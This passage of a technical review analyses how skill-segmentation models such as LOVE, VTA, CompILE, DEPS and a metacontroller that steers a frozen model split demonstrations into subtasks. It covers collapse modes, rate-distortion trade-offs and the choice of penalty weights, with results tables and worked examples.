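The argument is weaker when the prior penalizes each new code. With ten equally likely codes, specifying one at each of thirteen steps takes 29.9 nats, compared with 6.9 for one per errand. But a low bottleneck strength can shrink this difference, and a KL term that counts a code at every time step, as in LOVE's ELBO, removes it. Whole-trajectory collapse is harder to rule out, because even LOVE's code length can be the same for subtask codes and whole-trajectory codes.

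### How training gets stuck

One-step collapse is also easy to reach. Kim and colleagues report that VTA's boundaries were unstable early in training and that its segments tended to be short. In a short segment, the quickest way to improve reconstruction is to copy the action into the code. Learning to walk to a heart from anywhere takes far more training, because the policy has to handle many maps.

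Once each code stands for a single action, removing a boundary makes reconstruction worse. On the walk to the heart, the third step goes north and the fourth is a pick-up. Suppose the policy for the "north" code gives a pick-up a probability of 0.01. If the model merges the two steps under that code, the distortion rises by about 4.6 nats. In the grid world LOVE's $\lambda$ never exceeds 0.05, so removing one of these segments lowers the weighted code length by at most $0.05 \ln 5 \approx 0.08$ nats, and gradient descent restores the boundary. A single skill for the whole errand would score better, but reaching it requires changing the policies and boundaries together. Jiang and colleagues found that one-action skills score poorly on their objective but still create local optima that are hard to escape.

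Training can also get stuck with too few codes. Suppose one code's policy gives the next action a probability of 0.6, and another code's untrained policy gives each of eight actions 0.125. Assigning the step to the untrained policy would add 1.57 nats of distortion, so the model assigns it to the first code. The untrained policy then gets less training, so the gap between the two grows. Gupta and colleagues saw some of their models collapse to a single discrete skill.

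### LOVE's grid-world comparison

To test whether a penalty on code length prevents collapse, Jiang and colleagues trained LOVE, VTA and a version of DDO on the 2,000 grid-world demonstrations. Their version of DDO kept the original objective and model structure but replaced the exact posteriors of Fox and colleagues with VTA's inference procedure. They ran each method from three random starting points, then kept the LOVE run with the shortest code length and the VTA and DDO runs with the best ELBO.

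The true boundaries separate one errand from the next. Precision is the share of predicted boundaries that are correct, and recall is the share of true boundaries that the model finds:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDO | 0.19 | 1 | 0.32 |
| DDO, segments of at least three steps | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| VTA | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| VTA, segments of at least three steps | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
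| LOVE | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Without a minimum skill length, DDO and VTA learned skills that perform a single action. Both models' recall is nearly perfect because cutting at every step catches every true boundary, but their precision is low because only about one step in five is a true boundary.

The three-step minimum prevents this but barely improves F1. The models may have cut as often as the minimum allowed. A precision of 0.19 implies about 16 steps for three errands, if the first step counts as a boundary. Blindly cutting such a recording at steps 1, 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 would give an expected precision of 0.28 and recall of 0.56, close to the scores of both constrained models. Two other failed models in the paper's appendix have almost identical scores: LOVE with only two codes, and a model that penalises the entropy of the codes but not the number of segments.

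LOVE has the same three-step minimum during training, so the minimum can't explain why its F1 is 0.92 rather than 0.36. The penalty is the most likely explanation. It was enough by itself on the coloured frames, but Jiang and colleagues report no grid-world run of LOVE without the minimum, so we don't know whether it would have been enough there too.

The way Jiang and colleagues chose runs may also have favoured LOVE. If all of VTA's runs fit the demonstrations about equally well, choosing by ELBO does little to find the best segmentation, while choosing by code length might. They also don't say whether they turned off the KL terms for DDO and VTA, as they did for LOVE. If they did, both had to learn from reconstruction alone, with no penalty for extra boundaries.

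The comparison is therefore weak evidence against the original DDO, whose exact likelihood does penalise switching and which learned longer movements between rooms. It also only partly supports compression as the explanation for LOVE's success. When Jiang and colleagues penalised just the number of segments, F1 was 0.86, so most of the improvement may come from penalising boundaries in any form.

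Some of the poor segmentations still gave useful skills. DDO's constrained skills tended to move towards objects, even though they stopped in seemingly random places. On new tasks with three objects, agents learned about as fast with these skills as with LOVE's. With five objects and a reward for each one, agents needed over eight times as many steps as with LOVE's skills, and with a single reward at the end they never earned it. VTA's skills were no better than having no skills.

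### What the simpler remedies assume

CompILE's length prior requires the user to guess a typical segment length, and its fixed number of segments limits both kinds of bad segmentation. Choosing the wrong number makes the boundaries less accurate. In the simulated-arm task with three targets, Kipf and colleagues report that CompILE placed 62 percent of boundaries exactly right with three segments, 53 percent with four and 30 percent with five. It often put the extra boundaries at the end of the recording, but sometimes it split a subtask.

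VTA's limits on the number and length of segments keep a model from cutting everywhere without telling it where to cut. If the two limits conflict, the one on the number takes priority. When Jiang and colleagues added them to VTA in the grid world, they obtained:

| Maximum segments | Maximum length | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
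| 5 | 5 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

The last row must contain an error, because its precision and recall would give an F1 of 0.59. Even with the correct number of segments and a generous maximum length, F1 was only 0.48. A maximum of five steps is worse partly because many errands take longer, so the model has to cut them. Jiang and colleagues object that such limits are a strong training signal that nobody can be expected to know in advance.

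Learning Options via Compression (LOVE) treats a minimum skill length as a weaker assumption, since useful skills almost always last several steps. LOVE enforces the minimum by masking boundaries during training and removes the mask when an agent uses the skills. This prevents the model from learning to separate very short subtasks. If a key is one square away, fetching it takes two steps, and LOVE has to combine them with part of another subtask. The right minimum also depends on the recording rate, since three steps last 0.15 seconds on a robot that records 20 steps per second.

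Restarts require more computing time but no knowledge of the subtasks. They work only if at least one run finds a good segmentation and the selection score can identify it.

### DEPS: making the policy depend on the code

Limits on segments do not stop the skill policy from ignoring its codes. DEPS, the method of Gupta and colleagues, addresses this by restricting the state information the policy receives. Each code combines a discrete skill $k$, such as grasping, with a vector of continuous parameters $z$, which might specify where to grasp. The experiments used up to ten skills, with four parameters each.

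One policy uses the states so far and a task description to choose a skill $k$, a second chooses the skill's parameters $z$, and a third, the skill policy, outputs the action. During training, an encoder that takes in the whole demonstration infers $k$ and $z$, and two KL terms keep its choices close to the first two policies' predictions. Those two policies are the prior, and the robot can use them after training because they don't need future steps. For LIBERO, the KL weights are 0.5 for skills and 0.01 for parameters.

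The first two policies receive the camera images, but the skill policy doesn't. It receives only a single number computed from the robot's own position:

$$s'_t = \tanh\big(w_{k,z} \cdot p_t + b_{k,z}\big),$$

where $p_t$ is a vector of measurements of the robot (nine in LIBERO) and a small network computes $w_{k,z}$ and $b_{k,z}$ from the code. For a reach towards a mug, $w_{k,z}$ could select the direction of the reach, so that $s'_t$ measures the arm's progress. The progress alone doesn't show where the mug is or whether the robot should grasp it, so the code has to supply this information.

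That creates a new risk, because parameters that changed at every step could encode the action. DEPS prevents this by averaging the encoder's parameter outputs over time, which gives each skill one vector per demonstration. As a result, a demonstration with two grasps in different places needs either two skills or one compromise vector. Gupta and colleagues suggest allowing several vectors per skill for longer tasks. They also added a penalty on large parameter values after noticing that the parameters spread apart during training.

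The discrete skill can still change at every step. DEPS has no minimum skill length, and Gupta and colleagues left out a separate stopping variable because it made training unstable. A boundary is a step where $k$ changes. They also found that giving $k$ directly to the skill policy could cause collapse to a single skill, so the policy receives only $z$ and $s'_t$. In practice, the vectors for different skills occupy separate regions, so $z$ still identifies the active skill.

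### How well DEPS works

For LIBERO, Gupta and colleagues trained on 80 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. For MetaWorld, another set of simulated robot-arm tasks, they used ten tasks with 50 scripted demonstrations each. They then adapted each model to new tasks for 500 gradient steps and tested it ten times along the way, with 20 attempts per test. The baselines were behavioural cloning with the same training tasks and PRISE, which builds skills from common sequences of action tokens. The table gives the average success rate over all ten tests, from five runs:

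| New tasks | DEPS | Behavioural cloning | PRISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, unfamiliar scenes and objects | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| The same tasks, three demonstrations each | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| LIBERO, long tasks | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| MetaWorld, standard set | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| MetaWorld, set used for PRISE | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

If we take only the best of the ten tests for each task, DEPS reaches 0.66 on the unfamiliar LIBERO scenes and behavioural cloning reaches 0.36. PRISE did much better in its original paper, where it had more fine-tuning. DEPS has almost no advantage on the long tasks, which mostly combine familiar ones. Gupta and colleagues suggest that reducing the state to one number may make DEPS's actions less accurate over long sequences.

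They also changed parts of DEPS and tested the results on the unfamiliar LIBERO scenes. These variants had three runs each, and ± gives the standard deviation across runs:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| DEPS, ten skills and a one-number state | 0.34 ± 0.08 |
| Two-number state | 0.13 ± 0.12 |
| Three-number state | 0.05 ± 0.04 |
| No compression, with memory of earlier robot states | 0.19 ± 0.05 |
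| Discrete skills only | 0.06 ± 0.02 |
| Continuous parameters only | 0.15 ± 0.16 |
| Up to 20 skills | 0.47 ± 0.01 |

The one-number state clearly helps, but it is less clear why. If success depended only on how strongly the skill policy needs the code, the version without compression should do worst. But it did better than the versions with two or three numbers, even though it also had a memory that could make the code less necessary. All of these versions withheld images from the skill policy, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of that restriction, which most directly addresses the 84 percent result. Gupta and colleagues also report no test without the fixed parameters, so we can't tell how much those contribute.

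Gupta and colleagues show examples in which the skills correspond to grasping, moving and releasing objects. Within a skill, the compressed state rises or falls steadily, and it jumps when the skill changes, as expected if it tracks progress through a movement. However, they don't compare the segment boundaries with annotations. The higher success rates are only indirect evidence of a good segmentation, because hiding the images from the skill policy could improve performance in new scenes even if the boundaries were poor.

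## How does the strength of the bottleneck set the length of segments?

Raising the bottleneck strength increases the penalty on information in the skill codes, so a model can lower its training loss by using fewer codes, each covering more steps. As the penalty rises, segments may lengthen steadily, or their length may stay the same over a wide range of penalties and then jump. Which of these happens depends on how much accuracy the model loses with each code removed.

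### A worked example

Take the thirteen-step walk to the heart, the tree and the key, and suppose that a model can describe it in three ways. The distortions and rates are invented, and both are in nats:

| Description | Average segment | Distortion | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code for the trajectory | 13 steps | 12 | 1 |
| One code per subtask | 4.3 steps | 4 | 3 |
| One code per step | 1 step | 3 | 12 |

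Training minimises distortion plus $\alpha$ times rate, where $\alpha$ is the bottleneck strength. The totals are therefore $12 + \alpha$ for the trajectory code, $4 + 3\alpha$ for subtask codes and $3 + 12\alpha$ for step codes. Subtask codes beat the trajectory code when $4 + 3\alpha < 12 + \alpha$, which means $\alpha < 4$. They beat step codes when $4 + 3\alpha < 3 + 12\alpha$, which means $\alpha > 1/9$. So they win for every $\alpha$ between 1/9 and 4:

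| $\alpha$ | Trajectory code | Subtask codes | Step codes | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12.05 | 4.15 | 3.60 | Step codes |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 5.5 | 9 | Subtask codes |
| 2 | 14 | 10 | 27 | Subtask codes |
| 5 | 17 | 19 | 63 | Trajectory code |

The best segmentation is the same at $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 3$, although the second penalty is fifteen times as large. A researcher who knew nothing about the task would have a good chance of landing in this range by trying a few values.

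### Why a wide window needs a kink

Removing a nat of rate lowers the total only if it adds less than $\alpha$ nats of distortion, where $\alpha$ is the bottleneck strength. In the example, replacing step codes with subtask codes saves 9 nats of rate and adds 1 nat of distortion, or 0.11 nats of distortion per nat saved. Replacing subtask codes with a single trajectory code saves only 2 nats of rate and adds 8 nats of distortion, or 4 per nat saved. Subtask codes therefore give the lowest total when $\alpha$ is between 0.11 and 4.

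On a plot of distortion against rate, the curve drops steeply from the trajectory code to the subtask codes and is almost flat from there to the step codes. The greater the difference between the slopes on either side of this kink, the wider the window.

Suppose that the subtask codes had a distortion of 10.36 instead of 4. The three descriptions would lie on a straight line and tie at $\alpha \approx 0.82$. As $\alpha$ rose past that value, the best choice would switch from step codes to the trajectory code, and segment length would jump from one step to thirteen. With a distortion of 11, subtask codes would not be optimal at any $\alpha$.

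A smoothly curved trade-off allows intermediate lengths, but they aren't stable as $\alpha$ changes. Suppose that $n$ segments have a rate of $n$ nats and a distortion of $16/n$. Three segments are then optimal when $\alpha$ is between 1.33 and 2.67, four when it is between 0.8 and 1.33, and five when it is between 0.53 and 0.8. Each number of segments is optimal only in a narrow range, so the result depends mostly on which $\alpha$ the researcher happened to pick. This matters for later use because, as Klissarov and colleagues point out, a poorly matched decomposition can slow learning.

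The kink is exact when the input fully determines the target that its encoding has to predict. Kolchinsky and Tracey (2018) considered this case in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*. Each nat that the encoding keeps can improve the prediction by one nat, until the encoding contains everything about the target. More information doesn't help after that, so the curve is a straight slope followed by a flat line. According to the theorem as restated in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (2019), the corner is the best solution for every penalty weight strictly between 0 and 1, and all the points on the slope tie at a weight of exactly 1.

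Kolchinsky and Tracey present this as a problem because varying the weight can't recover the points between the ends of the slope. For segmentation it is an advantage if the corner is the description we want. But they also show that trivial solutions exist at every point on the curve. So even at a corner, where we know how much information the codes carry, they could still carry it in a useless form.

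If the demonstrator makes one decision per subtask, the curve of prediction error against the number of codes should bend sharply at one code per subtask. Up to that point, each added code specifies a choice that affects many steps. Further codes can only describe details, such as which of two equally short routes the demonstrator happened to take.

### How the metacontroller reads and steers a frozen model

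The best evidence for such a kink in a trained model comes from Kobayashi and colleagues at Google. Their base model, a frozen sequence model, predicts each next action and observation from the history. A metacontroller reads and changes the base model's internal activations.

The activations in question are the residual stream, a vector of 256 numbers that each layer of the network reads and adds to. About halfway through the layers, the metacontroller takes this vector $e_t$ and applies

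$$e_t \leftarrow e_t + U_t e_t,$$

where $U_t$ is a matrix. If $U_t$ is zero, the base model predicts the action as before. Other matrices can push its predictions towards a particular target square.

A small network, the decoder, computes $U_t$ from a skill code $z_t$ of eight numbers. During training, an encoder with access to the entire recording proposes a new code at every step. It outputs a mean $\mu_t$ and a variance $\Sigma_t$ and draws the proposal $\tilde z_t$ from the corresponding Gaussian. A gate then decides how much of the proposal to use:

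$$z_t = \beta_t \odot \tilde z_t + (1 - \beta_t) \odot z_{t-1}.$$

Here $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication, and $\beta_t$ is the gate's value at step $t$, between 0 and 1. This $\beta_t$ is unrelated to CompILE's bottleneck strength $\beta$. A value near 0 keeps the old code and continues the segment, while a value near 1 replaces the old code with the proposal and starts a new segment.

The gate uses only the current activations, a memory of earlier ones and the previous code, so an agent can use the same gate while it acts, without the separate termination policy that CompILE needs. Kobayashi and colleagues acknowledge that this only works if the end of a subtask can be detected when it happens, which they assumed for their environments.

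With the base model's parameters $\theta$ fixed, training adjusts the metacontroller's parameters $\phi$ to minimise

$$L(\phi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ -\ln p_{\theta,\phi}(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, z_{1:t}) + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big( \mathcal{N}(\mu_t, \Sigma_t) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I) \big) \Big],$$

averaged over the demonstrations, where $o_{1:t}$ are the observations so far. The first part is the distortion and the KL part is the rate. The loss contains no preferred segment length and no limit on the number of segments. CompILE requires the user to supply both, a drawback that *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) also lists.

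### Why sparse switching is cheap

The KL term appears at every time step and its formula doesn't contain the gate, so longer segments might seem not to reduce the total KL. That was the case in LOVE's ELBO, where a KL term at every step counted the code in use repeatedly.

The metacontroller's penalty applies to the proposal instead. When the gate is closed, the proposal has no effect on the actions, so the encoder can output a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in every dimension. This matches the prior, so the KL divergence is zero. The proposal has to carry information only when the gate opens.

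Suppose encoding a subgoal takes 3 nats and a 30-step recording has three subgoals. If the gate opens once per subgoal, the rate is 9 nats. If it opens at every step and the encoder sends the current subgoal each time, the rate is 90 nats. The actions are the same in both cases, but at $\alpha = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.9 in the first and 9 in the second.

After training, the gate is nearly always close to 0 or 1, although no term in the loss directly encourages this. Kobayashi and colleagues call this notable. A possible reason follows from their derivation, in which the KL divergence is the same for any gate value above zero. An informative proposal therefore adds as much to the penalty at a gate value of 0.1 as at 1. An uninformative proposal adds nothing to the penalty, but it is random noise, and a slightly open gate mixes that noise into the code. At a gate value of 0.1, ten steps of uninformative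 proposals leave only $0.9^{10} \approx 35$ percent of the original code. A gate that is either shut or fully open avoids both problems.

Earlier work got long segments by penalising switches directly. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) added a "deliberation cost" to a method that learns options from reward. The options lasted longer and did not get shorter during training, and the agent mostly ended them at intersections, where it had a decision to make. In the metacontroller, the penalty for a switch is $\alpha$ times the KL divergence of the new code, so it depends on how much information the code carries.

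### Which values of α could work?

In the invented example, subtask codes are the best option up to $\alpha = 4$. This is only possible if the policy predicts poorly without them, as CompILE's memoryless policies do. The metacontroller's base model has a memory, so it depends less on the codes.

If the base model already predicts the actions as well as the history allows, a code can't reduce distortion by more nats than it carries, because the ELBO never exceeds the log-likelihood. If $D_0$ is the distortion without codes, then any codes with distortion $D$ and rate $R$ satisfy $D + R \ge D_0$. They lower the total $D + \alpha R$ only if $\alpha R < D_0 - D$, which requires $\alpha < 1$ because $D_0 - D$ is at most $R$.

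Low values of $\alpha$ also pose a difficulty, because an ideal model would store every random detail of a recording whenever $\alpha$ is below 1. Each nat of rate it added would remove one nat of distortion, which is the straight-line trade-off that Alemi and colleagues described in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*. Training can favor subtask codes only if the model stores details inefficiently. The metacontroller may well do so, since it has to express each detail through a short noisy code and a linear change to a network that it can't retrain.

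### The sweep of α

Kobayashi and colleagues tested this in two environments. The first is a 7 by 7 grid world with eight coloured squares and four walls, where the agent visits squares in a set order. In the second, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant does a similar task on a 4 by 4 grid by controlling the torque at its eight joints. Every training demonstration contains three subgoals. A subgoal is a fixed pair of squares in the grid world and one coloured square for the ant.

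They set $\alpha$ to 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.17, 0.3, 0.5 and 1, and trained metacontrollers from ten random starting points at each value. They used the same base model throughout, picked at random from ten, because each base model has its own rate–distortion curve and averaging the curves would have blurred their shape. They then repeated the sweep with co-training, where the base model's weights change along with the metacontroller's.

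With the base model frozen, a range of $\alpha$ gave switches that lined up with the changes of subgoal in both environments, and the average segment was about a third of the recording. With co-training, most values of $\alpha$ gave a single switch at the very start, so one segment covered the whole recording (whole-trajectory collapse).

Kobayashi and colleagues plot distortion on the horizontal axis and rate on the vertical axis, so descriptions with equal totals lie on a line with slope $-1/\alpha$. On the frozen model's curve, a horizontal gap separates the aligned runs from runs with slightly less rate, because losing a little information there makes the predictions much worse. They argue that this abrupt change of slope makes the aligned solution best for a large range of $\alpha$. In the invented example, the corresponding slopes are $-9$ on one side of the subtask codes and $-1/4$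 on the other.

A gap alone wouldn't prove this. Suppose the step codes in the example reached zero distortion at a rate of 4 nats. The trajectory code would still be 8 nats of distortion away from the subtask codes, but the subtask codes would at best tie for the lowest total, at $\alpha = 4$. Several settings of $\alpha$ produced aligned switches, which is stronger evidence.

Kobayashi and colleagues labelled each switching pattern as aligned or not by hand. They call the segmentation "essentially perfect" and show three example recordings from each environment, but they report no boundary F1 or other score, so it is hard to say how closely the patterns aligned. Their non-zero settings cover only a factor of 20, so the sweep could not have revealed a window as wide as the factor of 36 in the invented example. For the grid-world sweep, they used a different version of the gate, based on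 Gumbel noise, because it gave a cleaner curve.

### Does pretraining supply the structure?

Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the difference between the frozen and co-trained models to what the base model learned beforehand. In their view, predicting actions builds an internal representation of subgoals, and co-training does not preserve it.

There is good evidence that the representation exists. In the grid world, linear classifiers name the current subgoal with an accuracy that rises from about 30 percent to about 50 percent halfway through the network, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four. In a more direct test, which used the true subgoal labels, the researchers trained one steering matrix for each subgoal. When they switched the matrices on in the right order, the frozen model completed longer tasks with new orders of subgoals at a high success rate. Steering worked best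 near the middle of the network and generally worked better after longer pretraining.

However, pretraining alone isn't enough to produce subgoal-aligned switching. The main text describes the co-trained baseline as starting from scratch, but according to the appendix, co-training for the ant started from the pretrained weights, and the subgoal-aligned switching still disappeared. In the grid world, co-training started from random weights, so that comparison changes both the initial weights and whether the model is frozen. The ant result suggests that freezing the model matters at least as much as what the model has learned.

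The list of training tasks shows why co-training might lead to one code for the whole recording. The grid world has 16 training tasks, each made of three of the four pairs of squares. If the tasks are equally common, a code that names the task carries $\ln 16 \approx 2.77$ nats. Three codes that each name one of four pairs carry $3 \ln 4 \approx 4.16$ nats, because the prior treats them as independent even though only some orders occur. If a policy can follow a task code as well as it follows three pair codes, it therefore does better on the objective with the task code at every positive $\alpha$. Co-training allows the base model to become such a policy. On this account, the collapse to one code is optimal under the objective, so better optimisation wouldn't remove it.

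A frozen base model is much less able to do this, because its weights were set before any codes existed and one fixed matrix would have to steer it to three subgoals in turn. Like DEPS's one-number state, freezing restricts what a policy can learn to do with a code. This makes whole-trajectory codes inaccurate, which is necessary for a kink.

Freezing base models after different amounts of pretraining and repeating the sweep of $\alpha$ on each would separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of freezing. If pretraining supplies the structure, the range of good $\alpha$ values should widen as the model learns to represent subgoals. Kobayashi and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining in their experiments with linear classifiers and steering matrices, both trained with subgoal labels, but they report no sweep of $\alpha$ across different amounts of pretraining.

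### What the small tasks leave open

Both environments have a built-in hierarchy, and the grid world's subgoals are also the units that repeat. A subgoal that begins at square 0 always continues to square 1, one that begins at square 2 continues to square 3, and so on. The true labels divide each recording into three subgoals, although an observer might reasonably count six, one per coloured square. Compression should also produce three segments, because the squares in a pair always occur together. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when an annotator's units differ from the ones that save the most information.

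The codes control the ant less reliably than one might expect from the switching plots. The researchers collected codes that were active when the ant reached a certain square, then switched one on partway through a new episode. This raised how often the ant reached the square from 23 to 36 percent. For a pair of squares that never occurred in that order in training, the rate rose from 10 to 24 percent. Some of these episodes required the ant to turn back from another square, which the demonstrations rarely show.

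The metacontroller also needs cleaner demonstrations than the base model does. Adding random actions to the pretraining data did little harm, but the metacontroller compressed subgoals better when its own training data was closer to optimal behaviour. For the ant, the researchers removed the random variation from the expert's actions before training the metacontroller.

The rate–distortion account would predict this. Suppose the invented example had 5 more nats of random variation, which only step codes could store, at 5 extra nats of rate. Subtask codes would then have a distortion of 9 and a rate of 3, and step codes would have a distortion of 3 and a rate of 17. The lower end of the window would rise from 0.11 to 0.43. Human demonstrations vary a great deal from one step to the next, so they could narrow the window in the same way.

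Kobayashi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent to pick a new code each time the gate opened. The tasks had more subgoals and a single reward at the end, and the agent reached a high success rate in both environments. Ordinary fine-tuning, CompILE, the co-trained metacontroller and a metacontroller with its gate always open failed to learn the tasks within a million episodes.

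These runs covered all ten base models, so useful switching wasn't limited to the one base model in the sweep. But the researchers chose $\alpha$ and the other settings for each method by their success on the final tasks, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have picked a good $\alpha$ from the demonstrations alone.

The CompILE comparison needs care because the researchers built that baseline themselves. They replaced the metacontroller with CompILE's encoder and had it steer the same kind of sequence model, starting from the pretrained weights. This gives the skill policy a memory, which Kipf and colleagues had warned against. The baseline allowed at most four segments, and its prior on switching was set to 10 in both environments, even though an episode can last 100 steps in the grid world and 500 for the ant. The researchers tried six penalty weights for the codes and six for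 the boundaries. Still, the comparison shows only that this adaptation failed at the reinforcement-learning tasks, not how well either model places boundaries.

Kobayashi and colleagues advise caution about the size of their advantage because the tasks are so controlled. No replication of the $\alpha$ sweep appears to have been published. An independent open-source version, listed as ecosyste.ms' *metacontroller* (2025), had reached an "initial working state" by February 2026 on BabyAI, a different grid world. Its contributors were still building the original paper's environment, and the project's description includes no results for different values of $\alpha$.

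### Other sweeps of a segmentation penalty

Few researchers report how segment length changes with penalty weight, although Jiang and colleagues found that LOVE's results depend on its $\lambda$. The clearest recent example is *FOCI Policy* (2026), which has no skill codes and divides robot demonstrations with change-point detection. This method looks for times when the statistics of a recording change, and a penalty factor controls how many change points it finds. The researchers tested a range of penalties on ten extra demonstrations for each of 18 simulated tasks. For each penalty, they charted the length of the part where the robot interacts with an object, and a score that combines this length with how much the movements vary between demonstrations. Because there are no codes, this penalty affects the boundaries directly, and a good value for it is little help in choosing $\alpha$.

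GateL0RD, from *Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains* (2021), is more similar to the metacontroller. It is a recurrent network with gates that control when its internal state changes. Its penalty, weighted by $\lambda$ (unrelated to LOVE's), counts the changes regardless of their size. The paper plots the internal state at several values of $\lambda$, but only for one example sequence.

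The GateL0RD experiments also included versions with ordinary continuous gates and a penalty on how far they open. Those versions strongly overfitted to accidental regularities in the timing of the training data. The metacontroller's gate is also continuous and has no penalty of its own, yet it ended up switching rarely. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the metacontroller's frozen base model and the penalty on its proposals may keep switching rare, as GateL0RD does by penalizing the number of changes.

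## How can the penalty and the number of segments be chosen without labels?

Kobayashi and colleagues chose the metacontroller's $\alpha$ by its success on the final tasks. Someone with only unlabeled recordings can't measure that success or tune on boundary F1, which requires annotated boundaries. They have to choose the settings using the recordings or what they already know about the task, though some of that knowledge is part of what the segmentation is supposed to find.

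### What each model asks for

| Model | Number of segments | Number of codes | Penalty weight | Segment length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDO, DDCO | Free | Preset (DDCO uses cross-validation) | None | Free |
| CompILE | Fixed at $M$ | 10 in the grid world | $\beta$, from 0 to 1 | Poisson prior with rate 3 |
| VTA | Upper limit | Continuous codes | None | Upper limit |
| LOVE | Free | 10 | $\lambda$, or a limit on the loss | Minimum of three steps in the grid world |
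| Metacontroller | Free | Continuous codes | $\alpha$ | Free |

CompILE's $M$ gives the model the most help. In the thirteen-step walk to the heart, the tree and the key, each of the twelve steps after the first can start a new segment, so there are $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ possible segmentations. Only 66 of them have exactly three segments, so setting $M = 3$ rules out 98 percent of the possibilities before training starts, provided the model leaves no segment empty. LOVE's minimum segment length of three steps leaves only 28, but these have anywhere from one to four segments, so the model still has to find the number of subtasks.

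The number of codes can also give the method information about the task. Kipf and colleagues used ten codes in a world with ten types of object, but someone with unfamiliar recordings wouldn't have known to choose ten.

A fixed $M$ also assumes that every demonstration has the same number of subtasks. This is true if the demonstrations come from a program that always fetches three objects. But if a person drops a key in one demonstration and goes back for it, that demonstration has extra subtasks, and no single $M$ is right for the whole dataset.

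### CompILE with the wrong settings

To see how much the settings matter, Kipf and colleagues varied two of them on the simulated-arm task, also called the reacher task. Every demonstration had three targets and therefore two true boundaries. The scores are percentages, with standard deviations over five runs:

| Setting | Exact accuracy | F1 | F1, one step of tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M = 3$, temperature 1 | 62.0 ± 4.5 | 74.3 ± 3.3 | 78.9 ± 2.5 |
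| $M = 4$ | 53.4 ± 6.3 | 66.6 ± 5.5 | 75.3 ± 3.1 |
| $M = 5$ | 29.8 ± 6.1 | 47.3 ± 5.5 | 65.6 ± 2.9 |
| Temperature 0.1 | 40.9 ± 5.3 | 55.3 ± 5.7 | 67.0 ± 2.4 |
| Temperature 0.01 | 36.3 ± 6.0 | 50.3 ± 5.2 | 66.4 ± 3.6 |

Exact accuracy falls by half when the model has two extra segments, so Kipf and colleagues understate the effect in saying that too many segments "slightly" degrade results.

But some of that fall occurs because accuracy compares boundaries in order, the first predicted boundary with the first true one, the second with the second, and so on. Suppose the true boundaries are at steps 5 and 11, and a model with four segments puts boundaries at 5, 8 and 11. It has found both true boundaries, but its accuracy on them is 50 percent because its second prediction is 8 instead of 11. F1 doesn't depend on the order, so it is 80 percent.

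F1 has a similar problem, because surplus boundaries lower precision even if the model finds every true one. If every surplus boundary counts as an error, the best possible F1 is 80 percent with $M = 4$ and 67 percent with $M = 5$. The exact F1 scores would then mean that CompILE found about 83 percent of the true boundaries with four segments, 71 percent with five and 74 percent with the correct three, so one extra segment didn't lower recall. But the paper doesn't specify whether surplus boundaries at the end of the recording count. If they don't, the model did miss more of the true boundaries with extra segments than with three.

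In the tolerance column, allowing an error of one step raises F1 by 18 points with five segments and by less than 5 with three, which means many boundaries in the five-segment runs were only one step (0.06 seconds) off. An offset that small may not matter much to someone who wants reusable skills. The experiment did not test $M$ below three, where the model would have to merge subtasks.

Although the temperature contains no information about the subtasks, lowering it to 0.1 reduces F1 more than adding a fourth segment does. Kipf and colleagues found that starting at 1 and gradually lowering the temperature could improve the results slightly, depending on the schedule, but they kept it at 1 for simplicity. That is also the sensible default without labels, because choosing a schedule by its boundary scores would require the true boundaries.

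### LOVE's limit on the loss

LOVE replaces the choice of a penalty weight with a choice about accuracy. The user first trains the model without compression and records its loss, the negative ELBO. They then set a limit $C$ slightly above that loss; Jiang and colleagues suggest 5 percent. The final training run solves

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{code}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad -\text{ELBO}(\theta) \le C.$$

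Dual gradient descent enforces the limit by adjusting $\lambda$ during training. While the loss is below $C$, the model can lose some accuracy, so $\lambda$ rises and the model compresses more. If the loss goes above $C$, $\lambda$ falls until the model reconstructs the data well enough again.

Jiang and colleagues compared this with five fixed weights on the two datasets of coloured frames. The table gives boundary F1 over five runs:

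| | Simple Colors | Conditional Colors |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.67 ± 0.27 | 0.84 ± 0.06 |
| $\lambda = 0.03$ | 0.80 ± 0.21 | 0.92 ± 0.02 |
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.91 ± 0.02 | 0.90 ± 0.03 |
| $\lambda = 0.3$ | 0.95 ± 0.06 | 0.82 ± 0.08 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 0.74 ± 0.08 | 0.87 ± 0.08 |
| Automatic $\lambda$ | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| VTA | 0.82 ± 0.13 | 0.83 ± 0.19 |

The scores of 0.91 and 0.90 in LOVE's main comparison with VTA come from the fixed weight of 0.1, so they are lower than the scores the automatic method achieves.

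LOVE's performance is more sensitive to the penalty weight than Jiang and colleagues suggest. They describe it as stable within a factor of three of 0.1, but LOVE does no better than VTA on Simple Colors at 0.03 or on Conditional Colors at 0.3. The best fixed weight is 0.3 for Simple Colors and 0.03 for Conditional Colors, even though the sequences look much alike. Choosing both weights would have required the true boundaries, so the automatic method's score of 0.99 on both datasets is a strong result.

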